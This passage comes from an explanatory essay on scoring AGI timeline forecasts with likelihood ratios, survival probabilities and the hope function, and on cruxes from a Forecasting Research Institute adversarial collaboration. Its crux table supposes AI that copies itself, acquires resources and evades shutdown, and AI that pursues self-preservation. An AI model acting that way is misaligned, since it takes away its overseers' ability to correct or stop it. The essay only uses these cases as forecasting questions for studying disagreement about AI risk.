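When the generalist expects 1.5 hours, a hit favours the insider 30:1, and a miss of three standard deviations towards the generalist's forecast favours the generalist 10:1. A miss of the same size in the other direction also favours the insider, because the generalist's forecast was further from the result.

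Kokotajlo's version of the August model had given less than 4% to the outcome that surprised insiders in November, when progress was faster than forecast. That miss would count against the model in a comparison with a rival forecast that had given the outcome 10%, but in its favour in a comparison with a slower forecast that had given it 0.5%, even though the model was badly wrong.

A sharp forecast loses more from a miss than it gains from a hit only when the rival forecast is wider. Suppose the two are equally sharp, with the generalist as confident in 3 hours as the insider is in 6. A 6-hour horizon then favours the insider by about 3,000:1, and a 3-hour horizon favours the generalist by the same ratio.

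Measurement error makes a hit count less for the insider and a miss count less against it. If the error in the measured horizon has a standard deviation of half a doubling, both sides have to widen their forecasts, and the generalist's is then only twice as wide as the insider's. If both forecasts are centred on six hours, a measured horizon of exactly six hours favours the insider by 2:1, down from 4:1 without the error. A measured horizon of 3.6 hours leaves the odds almost unchanged, whereas without the error it would favour the generalist by 17:1.

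The psychologist Paul Meehl described a similar effect in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* (1967). Physical theories often predict a definite value, so better measurement makes the test harder to pass, and passing it gives the theory stronger support. Theories in psychology often predict only that some difference exists, and better measurement makes a difference easier to find. Similarly, a more precise benchmark only makes it easier to confirm a forecast that AI will make "some progress".

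### Yes-or-no questions

Many forecasts concern whether something will happen by a date. Let the insider give it probability p and the generalist a lower probability q. A "yes" multiplies the insider's odds by p/q. A "no" divides them by (1 − q)/(1 − p). A "yes" moves the odds more when

p/q > (1 − q)/(1 − p)

Multiplying out gives p − p² > q − q², which is the same as p − q > (p − q)(p + q). Since p is larger than q, both sides can be divided by p − q, which leaves

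p + q < 1

A hit helps the insider's case more than a miss hurts it if the two probabilities add up to less than 100%, and less if they add up to more than 100%.

| Insider's probability | Generalist's probability | Sum | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 120% | 3:1 for the insider | 7:1 against the insider |
| 70% | 30% | 100% | 2.3:1 for the insider | 2.3:1 against the insider |
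| 50% | 2% | 52% | 25:1 for the insider | about 2:1 against the insider |

A miss counts for more than a hit when the two sides' probabilities add up to more than 100%, which is true of only one of Amodei's two predictions. For "powerful AI" by early 2027, Redwood Research assumed a probability of 50% for Anthropic and gave 6% itself. These add up to 56%, so success would favor Anthropic's view by 8.3:1, while failure would count against it by only 1.9:1. For a "country of geniuses" by 2030, Amodei's 95% and a rival's 30% add up to 125%, so success would favor his view by only 3.2:1, while failure would count against it by 14:1.

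The same thing happens to any forecaster who gives probabilities for successively later deadlines. For an early deadline, both sides give AGI a low probability, so its arrival would be stronger evidence for the insiders than its absence would be against them. Both probabilities rise for later deadlines, and once their sum passes 100%, the absence of AGI becomes the stronger evidence. The same two views can therefore support or contradict the argument, depending on the deadline.

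The wording of a question can also make a hit count for more than a miss. In the two time-horizon forecasts centred on six hours, the insider gives a 68% chance that the horizon will fall between 5.0 and 7.1 hours, and the generalist gives 20%. Because these sum to 88%, which is less than 100%, a "yes" is the stronger evidence. It favours the insider by 3.5:1, while a "no" favours the generalist by 2.5:1. If the range is instead 3.6 to 10.1 hours, the probabilities are 99.7% and 55%. A "yes" then favours the insider by only 1.8:1, and a "no" favours the generalist by about 170:1. A "no" is weaker evidence in the narrower question because it covers near misses as well as large ones, and near misses are only weak evidence against the insider.

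The p + q rule compares changes in the odds, and comparing changes in percentage points can give a different answer. Suppose a reader gives the insider's view only a 20% chance of being the better one, and the insider gives an event 90% while the generalist gives it 30%. If the event happens, the reader's 20% rises to 43%, a gain of 23 points. If it doesn't, the 20% falls to 3%, a loss of 17 points. The second result changes the odds by a larger factor, but the reader had only 20 points to lose. Someone who says that bad news moves them more than good news should say whether they mean odds or percentage points.

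### What makes a prediction risky

Popper's lecture *Science* (1957) illustrates the risk a bold theory takes with Einstein's theory of gravitation, which implied that the sun would bend light from distant stars. Astronomers could check this only during an eclipse, by comparing photographs of stars near the sun with photographs of the same stars at night. In 1919 Arthur Eddington's expedition found the predicted shift. The test impressed Popper both because a clear failure would have refuted the theory and because nobody before Einstein would have expected the shift.

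Popper concluded that a confirmation should count only if it comes from a risky prediction, one that people without the theory would have expected to fail. Here, that means the generalist's probability q must be low. A narrow range makes a low q more likely but doesn't guarantee it, since the generalist may favour the same range. The argument that insiders have more ways to fail includes Popper's point that bold predictions are exposed to refutation, but omits his point that they gain more support if they survive testing.

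Meehl (1978), in *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks*, makes the point with weather forecasts. If a theory correctly predicts that it will rain some time in April, nobody is impressed, because everyone expected rain in April. If it correctly predicts rain on exactly seven days, people may take some interest but suspect luck. If it names the seven days correctly, they should start to take it seriously, and if it also gets the rainfall on each day about right, the theory must have considerable merit.

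There are 2,035,800 ways to choose seven days from thirty, so someone who was sure of seven wet days but had no idea which ones would have given the correct set a probability of one in 2,035,800. If the theory had given that set even a 10% chance, the likelihood ratio would be about 200,000:1 in the theory's favour.

Meehl notes that Popper and the Bayesians agree here, though they disagree about much else. A Bayesian says that the result had a low probability before anyone considered the theory. Meehl also warns that a failed prediction may refute one of the extra assumptions used to derive it without refuting the main theory. Insider forecasts have many such assumptions, for example about computing power, so their stated probabilities should allow for the chance that one is wrong.

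### Why the asymmetry isn't a bias

A method that can take 17:1 from the insider and give back only 4:1 might seem unfair. It isn't, because of a property of likelihood ratios that Turing noticed during the war. If the generalist is right, the expected likelihood ratio in the insider's favour is exactly 1. To calculate it, multiply the ratio for each result by that result's true probability and add them up:

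Σ q × (p/q) = Σ p = 1

The two yes-or-no examples confirm this. With 90% against 30%, the expected ratio is 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1/7 = 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. With 50% against 2%, it is 0.02 × 25 + 0.98 × 0.51 = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. A miss changes the ratio by a larger factor than a hit in the first example and by a smaller factor in the second, but the expected ratio is 1 in both.

To see why, suppose a bettor divides £1 among the possible results in proportion to the insider's probabilities, and a bookmaker pays out at odds that are fair by the generalist's probabilities. Whatever happens, the bettor gets back £1 times the likelihood ratio. If the generalist is right, the odds are fair, so the bettor gets back £1 on average. Bolder bets change how the winnings are spread but can't raise that average.

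This also limits how often evidence can strongly mislead. A ratio can't be negative, so if its average is 1, it can reach 20 or more at most one time in twenty. If the generalist is right, a result therefore has at most a 5% chance of favouring the insider by 20:1 or more. The same limit applies to results favouring the generalist if the insider is right.

In that second case, if the insider's time-horizon forecast is true, the expected ratio in the generalist's favour is also exactly 1. But 45% of that average comes from results at least three of the insider's standard deviations from the centre, which occur about once in 370 tries. Without any of them, a record would show an average of about 0.55. *Optimality of the Half-Order Exponent in the Turing–Good Identities for Bayes Factors* (Okada, 2026) shows that such a ratio can have infinite variance, as it does here. A correct sharp forecast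 usually gains a little and very occasionally loses a lot, so a short track record will often make its risks look smaller than they are.

Probabilities average differently from ratios. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* explains that the probability someone expects, on average, to hold after seeing the evidence must equal the probability they hold now. The essay gives the example of Friedrich Spee, a confessor to accused witches, who saw that the accusers took every response as proof of guilt. They counted fleeing as proof, and also staying, because they said the devil had kept the woman there. If both responses would have raised the probability of guilt, the accusers should already have held a higher probability before seeing either.

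For a yes-or-no question, the rule says that

chance of yes × rise after yes = chance of no × fall after no

If a reader finds the insider's 90% forecast and the generalist's 30% forecast equally credible, the reader gives "yes" a 60% chance, the average of the two. A "yes" raises the insider's probability of being the better forecaster from 50% to 75%, and a "no" lowers it to 12.5%. Weighted by their chances, the rise and the fall are both 15 points (0.6 × 25 and 0.4 × 37.5). With forecasts of 50% and 2%, the insider's probability has a 26% chance of rising to 96% and a 74% chance of falling to 34%. LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* makes the general point that a small chance of strong evidence one way has to balance a large chance of weak evidence the other way.

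Anyone who accepts the argument against the insiders can use this rule to test how they plan to update. They can move far towards the generalists after disappointing results and only slightly back after good ones, but only if they expect good results to be much more common. Someone who expects disappointment as often as success, but plans to update mostly on disappointment, expects to end up closer to the generalists, so they should either move there now or change how they plan to update.

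*Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result* shows that if a reader starts at 50%, the probability they give a view rises on average by as much when the view is true as it falls when the view is false. In the 90% and 30% example, the reader's probability for the insider rises to 69% on average if the insider is right and falls to 31% on average if the generalist is right. Both changes are 19 points, even though a single miss moves the reader further than a single hit.

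An insider and a generalist can therefore both expect evidence from the next few years to prove them right and win people over, without either being biased. *Information Validates the Prior* proves that, under certain conditions, two people who start from different beliefs each expect more informative evidence to bring the other's estimate closer to their own initial estimate.

### Why support for a correct trend builds slowly

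The insider can gain at most 4:1 from a result that the generalist also considers most likely. MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, explains where such a limit comes from. He compares two theories of the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. One says that each number is the previous one plus a fixed amount, and the other that a cubic formula with three unknown fractions generates the sequence. Both can fit the four numbers perfectly, but the cubic theory could have produced far more sequences, so this one was much less probable under it. With the ranges MacKay allows for the unknown numbers, the data favour the simpler theory by about forty million to one.

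He splits the probability that a theory gives to the data into two parts:

probability of the data ≈ best fit × Occam factor

The best fit is the probability of the data under the theory's setting that makes them most probable. The Occam factor is the share of the theory's original range of settings that still fits the data. If a theory could have accommodated four clearly different results and the data match only one, its Occam factor is about 1/4.

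Suppose the generalist's time-horizon forecast assumes that AI follows a trend as steady as the insider expects, but the generalist doesn't know which trend. Before the first result, the standard deviation of the generalist's uncertainty about the trend is 3.87 times the insider's standard deviation. A result of exactly six hours reduces it to 0.97 times. The Occam factor is 0.97/3.87 = 1/4, which accounts for all of the insider's 4:1 gain.

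The Occam factor doesn't always favour sharp forecasts. MacKay compares three models of increasing flexibility on a single measurement, and the middle one does best. The most flexible model spreads its probability too widely, and the simplest loses because even its best fit is poor. An insider with the wrong trend is in the same position as the simplest model.

A generalist who learns from results also becomes harder to beat. MacKay shows that the log probability a theory gives to a series of results is the sum of the log probabilities it gives to each one, with every prediction taking the earlier results into account. After one exact hit, the generalist knows roughly where the trend lies and narrows the next forecast, so a second exact hit favors the insider by only 1.4:1. After n results that average exactly what the insider predicted, the combined evidence favors the insider by √(1 + 15n)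 to 1. The table compares this with results that average one of the insider's standard deviations from the prediction, about 19% above the predicted horizon or 16% below it.

| Number of results | Average matches the insider's forecast | Average is one standard deviation off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4:1 for the insider | 2.5:1 for the insider |
| 5 | 9:1 for the insider | 1.4:1 against the insider |
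| 20 | 17:1 for the insider | 1,200:1 against the insider |
| 100 | 39:1 for the insider | about 10²⁰:1 against the insider |

Statisticians see this pattern when they test a precise "null" hypothesis, such as that a drug has no effect, against the alternative that it has some effect of unknown size. In *On the use of non‐local prior densities in Bayesian hypothesis tests*, Johnson and Rossell (2010) point out that in many such tests, evidence for a true alternative grows exponentially with sample size, while evidence for a true null grows more slowly than the sample. As a result, even a fairly large sample often can't strongly support a true null. They attribute this to the alternative usually giving substantial probability to effects so close to zero that the null would predict almost the same data.

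An insider's exact trend is like a null hypothesis, and the generalist's claim that there is "some trend or other" is like the alternative. The generalist's range includes the insider's trend and others very close to it, so if the insider is right, the generalist gradually learns to make nearly the same predictions. Further hits then provide very little evidence for one over the other. But only the generalist can adjust if the insider's trend is wrong.

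The insider's rate of gain depends on why the generalist's forecast is wide. A generalist who thinks progress is erratic, with every result scattering widely whatever came before, has no trend to learn. The insider then keeps gaining 0.9 nats from each result and would lead by about 100:1 after five typical ones. A wide range alone doesn't show which of these rates applies. It would help to ask how the generalist's next forecast would change after a result that matched the insider's prediction.

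Johnson and Rossell propose alternatives that give almost no probability to effects near the null. A generalist could do the same by giving little weight to trends close to the insider's. If the generalist multiplies the weight on each trend by the square of its distance from the insider's, one result exactly on the insider's forecast favors the insider by 64:1 instead of 4:1. Twenty results that average exactly on the forecast favor the insider by about 5,200:1 instead of 17:1. If the twenty results average one standard deviation off, the evidence against the insider also weakens, from 1,200:1 to 85:1.

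These figures are fair only if the generalist thinks the insider's trend is unlikely. They also depend on the width of the excluded region, which a reader has to choose. To avoid relying on a single width, a reader can show how the ratio changes with the distance between the two hypotheses, as *On Bayes factor functions* (2025) does for statistical tests. For time horizons, that would mean asking the generalist how far the trend would have to be from the insider's before the difference mattered for AGI.

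## What a year without AGI counts for

The two sides disagree about when AGI will arrive, and time horizons and coding speedups are proxies for that date. Nobody knows the date yet, but we do know that AGI hasn't arrived so far, and both sides gave that outcome a probability.

### Survival probabilities

A forecast's survival probability for a date is the probability that AGI will not have arrived by then. If F(t) is the probability of arrival by date t, the survival probability is

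S(t) = 1 − F(t)

If date t passes without AGI, the likelihood ratio is the ratio of the two survival probabilities:

generalist ÷ insider = S_generalist(t) / S_insider(t)

The forecasts in this table are invented for illustration. Each date means the end of that year.

| AGI by | Insider | Generalist | If AGI has not arrived | If AGI has arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 60% | 8% | 2.3:1 for the generalist | 7.5:1 for the insider |
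| 2035 | 85% | 15% | 5.7:1 for the generalist | 5.7:1 for the insider |
| 2040 | 95% | 21% | 16:1 for the generalist | 4.5:1 for the insider |

The generalist gives a 92% chance of no AGI by 2030 and the insider gives 40%, so reaching 2030 without AGI would favor the generalist's view by a factor of 2.3. For dates before 2035, AGI arriving would support the insider's view more strongly than its absence would count against it. The two effects are equal at 2035, where the two forecasts add up to exactly 100%, and the reverse holds for later dates. A reader who starts at even odds and sees no AGI would give the insider's view a 30% chance of being the better one after 2030, 15% after 2035 and 6% after 2040.

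The rows of the table overlap, so multiplying them together would count some years twice. The 5.7:1 for 2035 already includes the 2.3:1 for 2030, and the five years in between contribute only 2.5:1.

The last column lumps early and late arrivals together, but once AGI exists everyone will know roughly when it came. If it comes between 2036 and 2040, a period to which the insider gave 10% and the generalist 6%, the overall result favours the insider by 1.7:1. An arrival that late makes up for the 5.7:1 that the insider had lost by the end of 2035, but adds little beyond that.

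Survival probabilities can also distinguish between insiders' forecasts. In the August forecasts for the Automated Coder, Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that it would not exist by April 2030, while Lifland gave nearly 50%. If it doesn't exist by then, the odds shift by a factor of almost 5 from Kokotajlo's forecast towards Lifland's.

### One year at a time

The chance of getting through several years without AGI is the product of the chances of getting through each year in turn. Epoch AI writes out Davidson's forecast this way. The same calculation gives how much a single year without AGI counts as evidence.

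If the invented insider's yearly chance of AGI is constant from 2027 to 2030, it must be about 20% to reach 60% in four years. The generalist's is about 2%. A year without AGI therefore has a probability of 80% under the insider's forecast and 98% under the generalist's, which favours the generalist by about 1.2:1. The same method gives about 1.2:1 for each later year in the table. A reader who gave the insider's view a 50% chance of being right would lower that to 45% after one such year. The ratio would reach 16:1 only after all fourteen years to 2040 had passed without AGI.

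A forecast that concentrates its probability in one year loses more if the predicted event doesn't happen that year. The AI Futures Project's November update reports that all its authors think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. If "probably" means 60% and a rival forecast gives 15%, a 2027 without one would favour the rival by 2.1:1, nearly as much as the invented insider loses in four years.

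Until AGI arrives, its absence can only count against insiders. Suppose that the invented insider is right and AGI comes in 2033. By the end of 2032, six years without AGI will have moved the odds towards the generalist by a factor of 3.3. A reader who followed only whether AGI had arrived would trust the insider less and less until it did. Its arrival would then move the odds back by a factor of 11, leaving the insider ahead by 3.4:1.

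The first few failed years are weak evidence, since 2027 has an 80% chance of ending without AGI even if the insider is right.

The large gain in evidence from AGI's arrival would come too late to be useful. Redwood Research made this complaint about waiting until the middle of 2027 to judge Anthropic's prediction. If the prediction is wrong, people would like to know sooner, and if it is right, they need some sign while they can still change their plans.

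Other evidence can easily outweigh a factor of 1.2. In August 2026 Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Three months later there still wasn't one, but Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, had moved their dates earlier because METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true speed were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

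### Why base-rate forecasts barely move

Under Davidson's rule with a first-year chance of 1/300, the chance of AGI in 2027 is 1/370. If 2027 ends without AGI, the chance for 2028 is 1/371, and the median date for AGI moves only from 2395 to 2397.

The whole history of AI has moved this forecast very little, because a year without AGI barely lowers a forecast that gave AGI a small chance of arriving that year. In 1956, the rule gave a 5.1% chance of AGI within 16 years. In 2020, after 64 years without AGI, it gave a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036. Laplace's rule, which starts with a 1/2 chance of AGI in the first year, falls from 94% to 20% over the same period.

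Davidson concludes from this that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence that it is unlikely by 2036. In his framework, anyone who puts that chance below about 5% does so mainly because of their starting assumption. They must have believed that AGI was probably centuries or millennia away even before taking into account the failures since 1956.

Another year without AGI also does little to distinguish one slow forecast from another. Muehlhauser and Salamon's *Intelligence Explosion* (2012) compares AI's arrival to a coin tossed once a year. If the coin had a 10% chance of landing on "AI" each year, the probability of 56 years without AI would be only 0.3%. But the same 56 years would hardly help distinguish a coin that takes 200 years on average to land on "AI" from one that takes two million.

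A year without AGI is somewhat stronger evidence if the forecaster counts computing power instead of years. But Davidson's estimate on that basis, a 15% chance of AGI by 2036, is only about 1% a year, so a year without AGI is still almost no evidence against it.

### The hope function

Insiders often respond to a missed date by saying that AGI is now closer than ever. A person can, without contradiction, become less sure that something will happen and more inclined to expect it soon, though sometimes the response is a refusal to learn, as critics say.

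Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, explain how with a lost letter. There is an 80% chance that the letter is in a desk with eight drawers, and it is equally likely to be in any of them. Otherwise it is somewhere else. You open the drawers one by one and find nothing. The easiest way to work out the probabilities is to treat "somewhere else" as two more drawers that you can't open, so that the letter has ten equally likely places. After i empty drawers, 10 − i places remain and 8 − i of them are in the desk:

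chance that the letter is in the desk = (8 − i) / (10 − i)

chance that it is in the next drawer = 1 / (10 − i)

The first of these chances falls with every empty drawer, while the second rises. Falk and colleagues call them the long-term and short-term hope functions. They also consider a searcher who forgets which drawers she has opened and picks one at random each time, and they find that both chances fall.

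| Empty drawers so far | In the desk | In the next drawer | In the desk (forgetful searcher) | In the next drawer (forgetful searcher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% | 78% | 9.7% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% | 70% | 8.8% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% | 61% | 7.6% |

Suppose an insider is 80% sure that current methods will produce AGI within eight years, with each year equally likely, and thinks that otherwise they never will. After four years without AGI, the insider should lower that 80% to 67%, but raise the chance that current methods will produce AGI in the fifth year from 10% to 17%.

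As this insider's short-term hopes rise, each year without AGI becomes stronger evidence against them. If a generalist gives AGI a 2% chance each year, the first failed year shifts the odds toward the generalist by a factor of 1.09, the fifth by 1.2 and the eighth by 1.5. When someone says "closer than ever" after each miss, readers should count the next miss more heavily against them than the last.

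A base-rate forecast works like a searcher who forgets where he has looked. It has no list of steps left before AGI, so a year without AGI rules nothing out and only suggests that the yearly chance is low. Whether this model fits depends on whether the year brought progress, which the passage of time alone doesn't show. If researchers removed a known obstacle, or the length of tasks AI can complete grew as predicted, fewer steps remain and the chance for next year should rise. If the trend stalled, the year eliminated no steps, and the short-term and long-term chances should both fall.

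An intermediate case is an insider who gives AGI a constant 20% chance of arriving each year. Their median will always be about three years ahead, so it moves back a year with every year that passes without AGI. This slipping date adds no evidence against the insider beyond the years without AGI, which already count at 1.2:1 each, so a critic who counts both is counting the same evidence twice.

People find these updates hard. Falk and colleagues gave 61 students the desk problem and a similar one about waiting for a late bus. Only 12 saw that long-term hope falls while short-term hope rises, and none got the numbers right. Two shortcuts accounted for two-thirds of the answers. Some students kept the chance for the whole desk at 80% however many drawers were empty. Others kept the chance for each remaining drawer at 10%, which gives the desk a 40% chance after four empty drawers instead of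 the correct 67%.

It is easy to update too little or too much on years without AGI. A forecaster who still gives 80% for the same deadline after four such years has ignored them. Someone who only subtracts the probability they had assigned to those years has overreacted, because that probability has to be redistributed among all the remaining possibilities, including "much later" and "never".

When Falk and colleagues redrew the desk with ten drawers, two of them locked, a third of the students in one survey solved the problem. None of them could then solve the bus problem, which works the same way but has no extra drawers to look at. An AGI forecaster can do the equivalent of drawing the locked drawers by writing down, before the first year passes, a probability for every period, including "after 2100 or never".

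### When bad news widens the forecast

Unlike the searcher in the desk problem, who never learns anything about how the drawers work, AGI forecasters learn about the speed of progress. Slower progress can spread a narrow forecast over more years, as the AI Futures Project has acknowledged of its own forecast. Part of the reason is that the group expects computing power and the research workforce to grow more slowly later on. Each step of progress then takes longer, so the same uncertainty about how many steps remain covers more years.

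An insider who lowers their yearly chance of AGI after slow progress becomes harder to refute. If the hypothetical insider cuts it from 20% to 8%, the next year without AGI favours the generalist by about 1.07:1 instead of 1.2:1. The revision is a reasonable response to the evidence, but the evidence against the earlier forecast still counts. That forecast needs its own score, because otherwise an insider could avoid every loss by revising early enough.

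Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) shows the effect in an actual revision. At the start of 2025, the author gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to do all AI research and development without people by the start of 2029, and a 50% chance by the start of 2033. Later that year, the author lowered these to 15% and 45%.

The second forecast gives the period before 2029 ten percentage points less probability than the first. Five of those points went to 2029 through 2032, which rose from 25% to 30%, and the other five went to later years. If 2029 begins without such AI, that outcome will favor a rival who gave it 98% by 1.3:1 over the first forecast and by 1.15:1 over the second.

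The passing of a few months can't explain a change this large, because hardly anyone expected full automation in 2025. The author had thought it plausible that AI would by then complete eight-hour tasks half the time, but that jump hadn't come. Time horizons were doubling about every 135 days, faster than the 185 days of 2024, but the forecast still lengthened because progress fell short of what the author had expected.

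The forecast for full automation by the end of 2028 later went back up, from around 15% to a little under 30% in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, even though less time remained than in 2025. The main reason was that AI had become able to complete very large software projects whose results are easy to check.

### Questions that can resolve early

A year without AGI counts slightly against insiders. Smaller milestones produce a less obvious bias in the other direction. A question like "Will AI do X by the end of 2030?" can resolve "yes" on any day before the deadline, but can resolve "no" only when the deadline passes. In 2028, the only resolved questions of this kind will therefore be those answered "yes", which will make the side that expected fast progress seem more accurate than it is.

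Suppose the insider and the generalist forecast ten such questions at the start of 2027. The insider gives each a 70% chance of "yes" and the generalist 30%, so every "yes" favours the insider by 2.3:1 and every "no" favours the generalist by the same amount. Four of the ten resolve "yes", one each year. For simplicity, assume that the questions are independent and that both forecasters spread their probability evenly over the four years.

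| End of | Resolved so far | Counting resolved questions only | Counting all ten questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1 yes | 2.3:1 for the insider | 1.2:1 for the generalist |
| 2028 | 2 yes | 5.4:1 for the insider | 1.6:1 for the generalist |
| 2029 | 3 yes | 13:1 for the insider | 2.4:1 for the generalist |
| 2030 | 4 yes, 6 no | 5.4:1 for the generalist | 5.4:1 for the generalist |

The tally of resolved questions moves towards the insider for three years, then reverses in a single day, even though nothing new happens that day. The six questions that reverse it had been going against the insider all along, but the tally left them out until they resolved.

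The remedy is to wait until the deadline and then score all the questions that share it, including those that resolved years before. A reader who can't wait can score the open questions by their survival probabilities, as in the last column. The insider had given each question a 47.5% chance of still being open at the end of 2029, and the generalist 77.5%, so each of the seven open questions favours the generalist by 1.6:1. Together, these seven outweigh the three that resolved "yes". This method requires both sides to have said how they spread their probability over time, and few forecasters do.

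The bias has turned up in tests of AI systems as forecasters, which often use questions from the recent past whose answers are already known. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, compare this to a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether anyone will find alien life before 2040. The traveller can already know the answer only if it is "yes". They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, had resolved early in this way. They recommend keeping only questions for which every possible answer could be checked by the time of the test. The same rule works for comparing people, so a 2030 question belongs in a track record only from 2030 onwards, whatever the answer.

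Asking the question in the negative doesn't remove the bias. "Will X still be beyond AI at the end of 2030?" can resolve "no" early but "yes" only at the deadline, so the first results still favour whoever expected X to happen. The same bias affects public argument about AI. When a sceptic says that AI won't do something for ten years, an early success can refute the claim within months, but confirming it takes the full ten years. In a list of such claims, the failures will therefore appear first, even if most of the claims turn out to be correct.

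Early resolution favours insiders only because they usually give the event a higher probability. If the question is whether the time-horizon trend will break before 2030, generalists may give "yes" the higher probability, and the early tally would then favour them.

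## Choosing observations that could favour either side

A result seen before AGI arrives can favour one view over the other only if the two sides gave it clearly different probabilities and it bears on the date of AGI. The second condition is needed because a forecaster can be right about something that has little to do with when AGI will come. A reader can check both conditions in advance, and some of the most discussed results fail one of them.

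### An experiment in finding decisive questions

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree look together for evidence that would change their minds. The participants disagreed about existential risk rather than timelines, and forecast the probability that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction or a collapse of civilisation lasting at least a million years.

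The project described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, had 22 participants. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were concerned about AI, mostly AI safety researchers or generalist researchers who knew the subject well. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

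Each side learned to summarise the other's arguments well, but their forecasts hardly converged. The sceptics' median forecast moved from 0.1% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them credited the public and political reaction to OpenAI's GPT-4, not the sceptics' arguments. Small shifts are common in other fields too. Among the scholars surveyed in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% that they hadn't, and 41% that it was complicated.

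The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for "cruxes", meaning questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change forecasts of the risk. For the most promising ones, participants gave the probability of a "yes" and the probability of catastrophe if the answer was "yes". The organisers then worked out the probability of catastrophe if the answer was "no". These are the median figures for four of the questions:

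| Event by 2030 | Chance of "yes": concerned | Chance of "yes": sceptics | Risk after yes / no: concerned | Risk after yes / no: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Four peer-reviewed papers show AI pursuing subgoals, such as self-preservation, that serve almost any goal | 65% | 14% | 21% / 21% | 0.15% / 0.1% |
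| A theoretical solution to AI alignment wins broad agreement | 5% | 5% | 2% / 24% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| AI reliably writes 10,000 lines of code without bugs | 65% | 70% | 25% / 16% | 0.12% / 0.12% |

The groups disagreed strongly about the peer-reviewed papers, so a "yes" would favour the concerned group's forecast by 4.6:1. But it would barely change anyone's view of the risk, partly because some participants thought such behaviour was easy to demonstrate. A solution to alignment would greatly change the concerned group's view of the risk, but both groups gave it a 5% chance, so it couldn't show that either had forecast better. Only the finding about self-copying AI meets both conditions reasonably well.

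### Value of information

Rosenberg and colleagues ranked the questions with two measures. The value of information is how much one person expects an answer to change their forecast. It averages the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new forecast and the old one over the possible answers:

value of information = P(yes) × D(after yes ‖ now) + P(no) × D(after no ‖ now)

In one of their examples, Alice gives catastrophe a 20% chance and a certain finding about AI a 35% chance. The finding would raise her forecast to 28%, and its absence would lower it to 15.7%. These forecasts diverge from her original 20% by 0.0184 and 0.0061 nats, so the question's value is 0.35 × 0.0184 + 0.65 × 0.0061, or about 0.010 nats. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.50 nats to her. The question gives her about 2% of that maximum, which was enough to rank it among the concerned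 group's best.

An alarming event can have little value of information if it is improbable. If AI caused two disasters, the second larger than the first, the median sceptic's forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1.3%. But the sceptics gave such a pair of disasters only a 0.25% chance, so they expected to learn almost nothing from finding out whether it happened.

By this measure, each group's best question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would be swayed by other superforecasters, and the concerned group by well-known alignment researchers. Such a change would probably reflect new evidence, but a reader comparing the two views would do better to look at that evidence directly.

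A reader choosing between an insider and a generalist can use the same formula, with "the insider's forecast is better" as the uncertain claim. If the reader starts at even odds, the maximum is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" is worth 0.13 nats, or 19% of that maximum, using probabilities of 50% for Anthropic and 6% for Redwood Research. It would be worth nothing if both had given it 50%.

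### Value of discrimination

A question's value of discrimination is how much closer two people should expect their views to be once they know the answer. It can be negative, because some answers move their views further apart.

Rosenberg and colleagues work through the question about self-copying AI for two participants, whom they call Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points.

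| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of "yes" | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk after "yes" | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk after "no" | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The gap would widen after a "yes" and narrow after a "no". Rosenberg and colleagues weight the two answers using a 22% chance of "yes", which they get by taking the geometric mean of Blake's and Yael's odds. On their logarithmic measure of disagreement, the expected reduction is about 5%, which they translate into 1.2 of the 22.7 points. Averaging the gaps in points directly gives a reduction of 1.0. This was one of the best questions the project found.

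The reduction is small because neither person can expect, on average, to change their mind. If Blake and Yael agreed on the chance of "yes", the expected gap in points would not change, as long as Yael remained the more worried. The gap shrinks here only because the combined 22% is lower than Yael's 31.5%, which gives more weight to the answer that would reassure Yael. The Forecasting Research Institute similarly notes in its summary of the project that if one question could be expected to remove most of a large disagreement, the two sides would already disagree less.

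An outside reader could learn more from the answer than the 5% suggests. A "yes" would favour Yael's forecast on this question over Blake's by 2.1:1, and a "no" would favour Blake's by 1.2:1. With the two groups' median forecasts, 25% and 1%, a "yes" would favour the concerned group by 25:1. Blake and Yael would still disagree widely about the risk by 2100, because forecasting one question about 2030 well is limited evidence about the rest of the century.

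The 5% figure also doesn't apply to AGI timelines. Both groups expected AI to exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 (the sceptics gave this a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%), so their dispute was largely about what such AI would do. On timelines, results from before 2030 should be more informative, because many insiders expect AGI itself around then. The rankings are also uncertain, with only eleven people in each group. When Rosenberg and colleagues resampled the participants, they found that the order of most questions depended a lot on chance.

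### The Millennium Prize question

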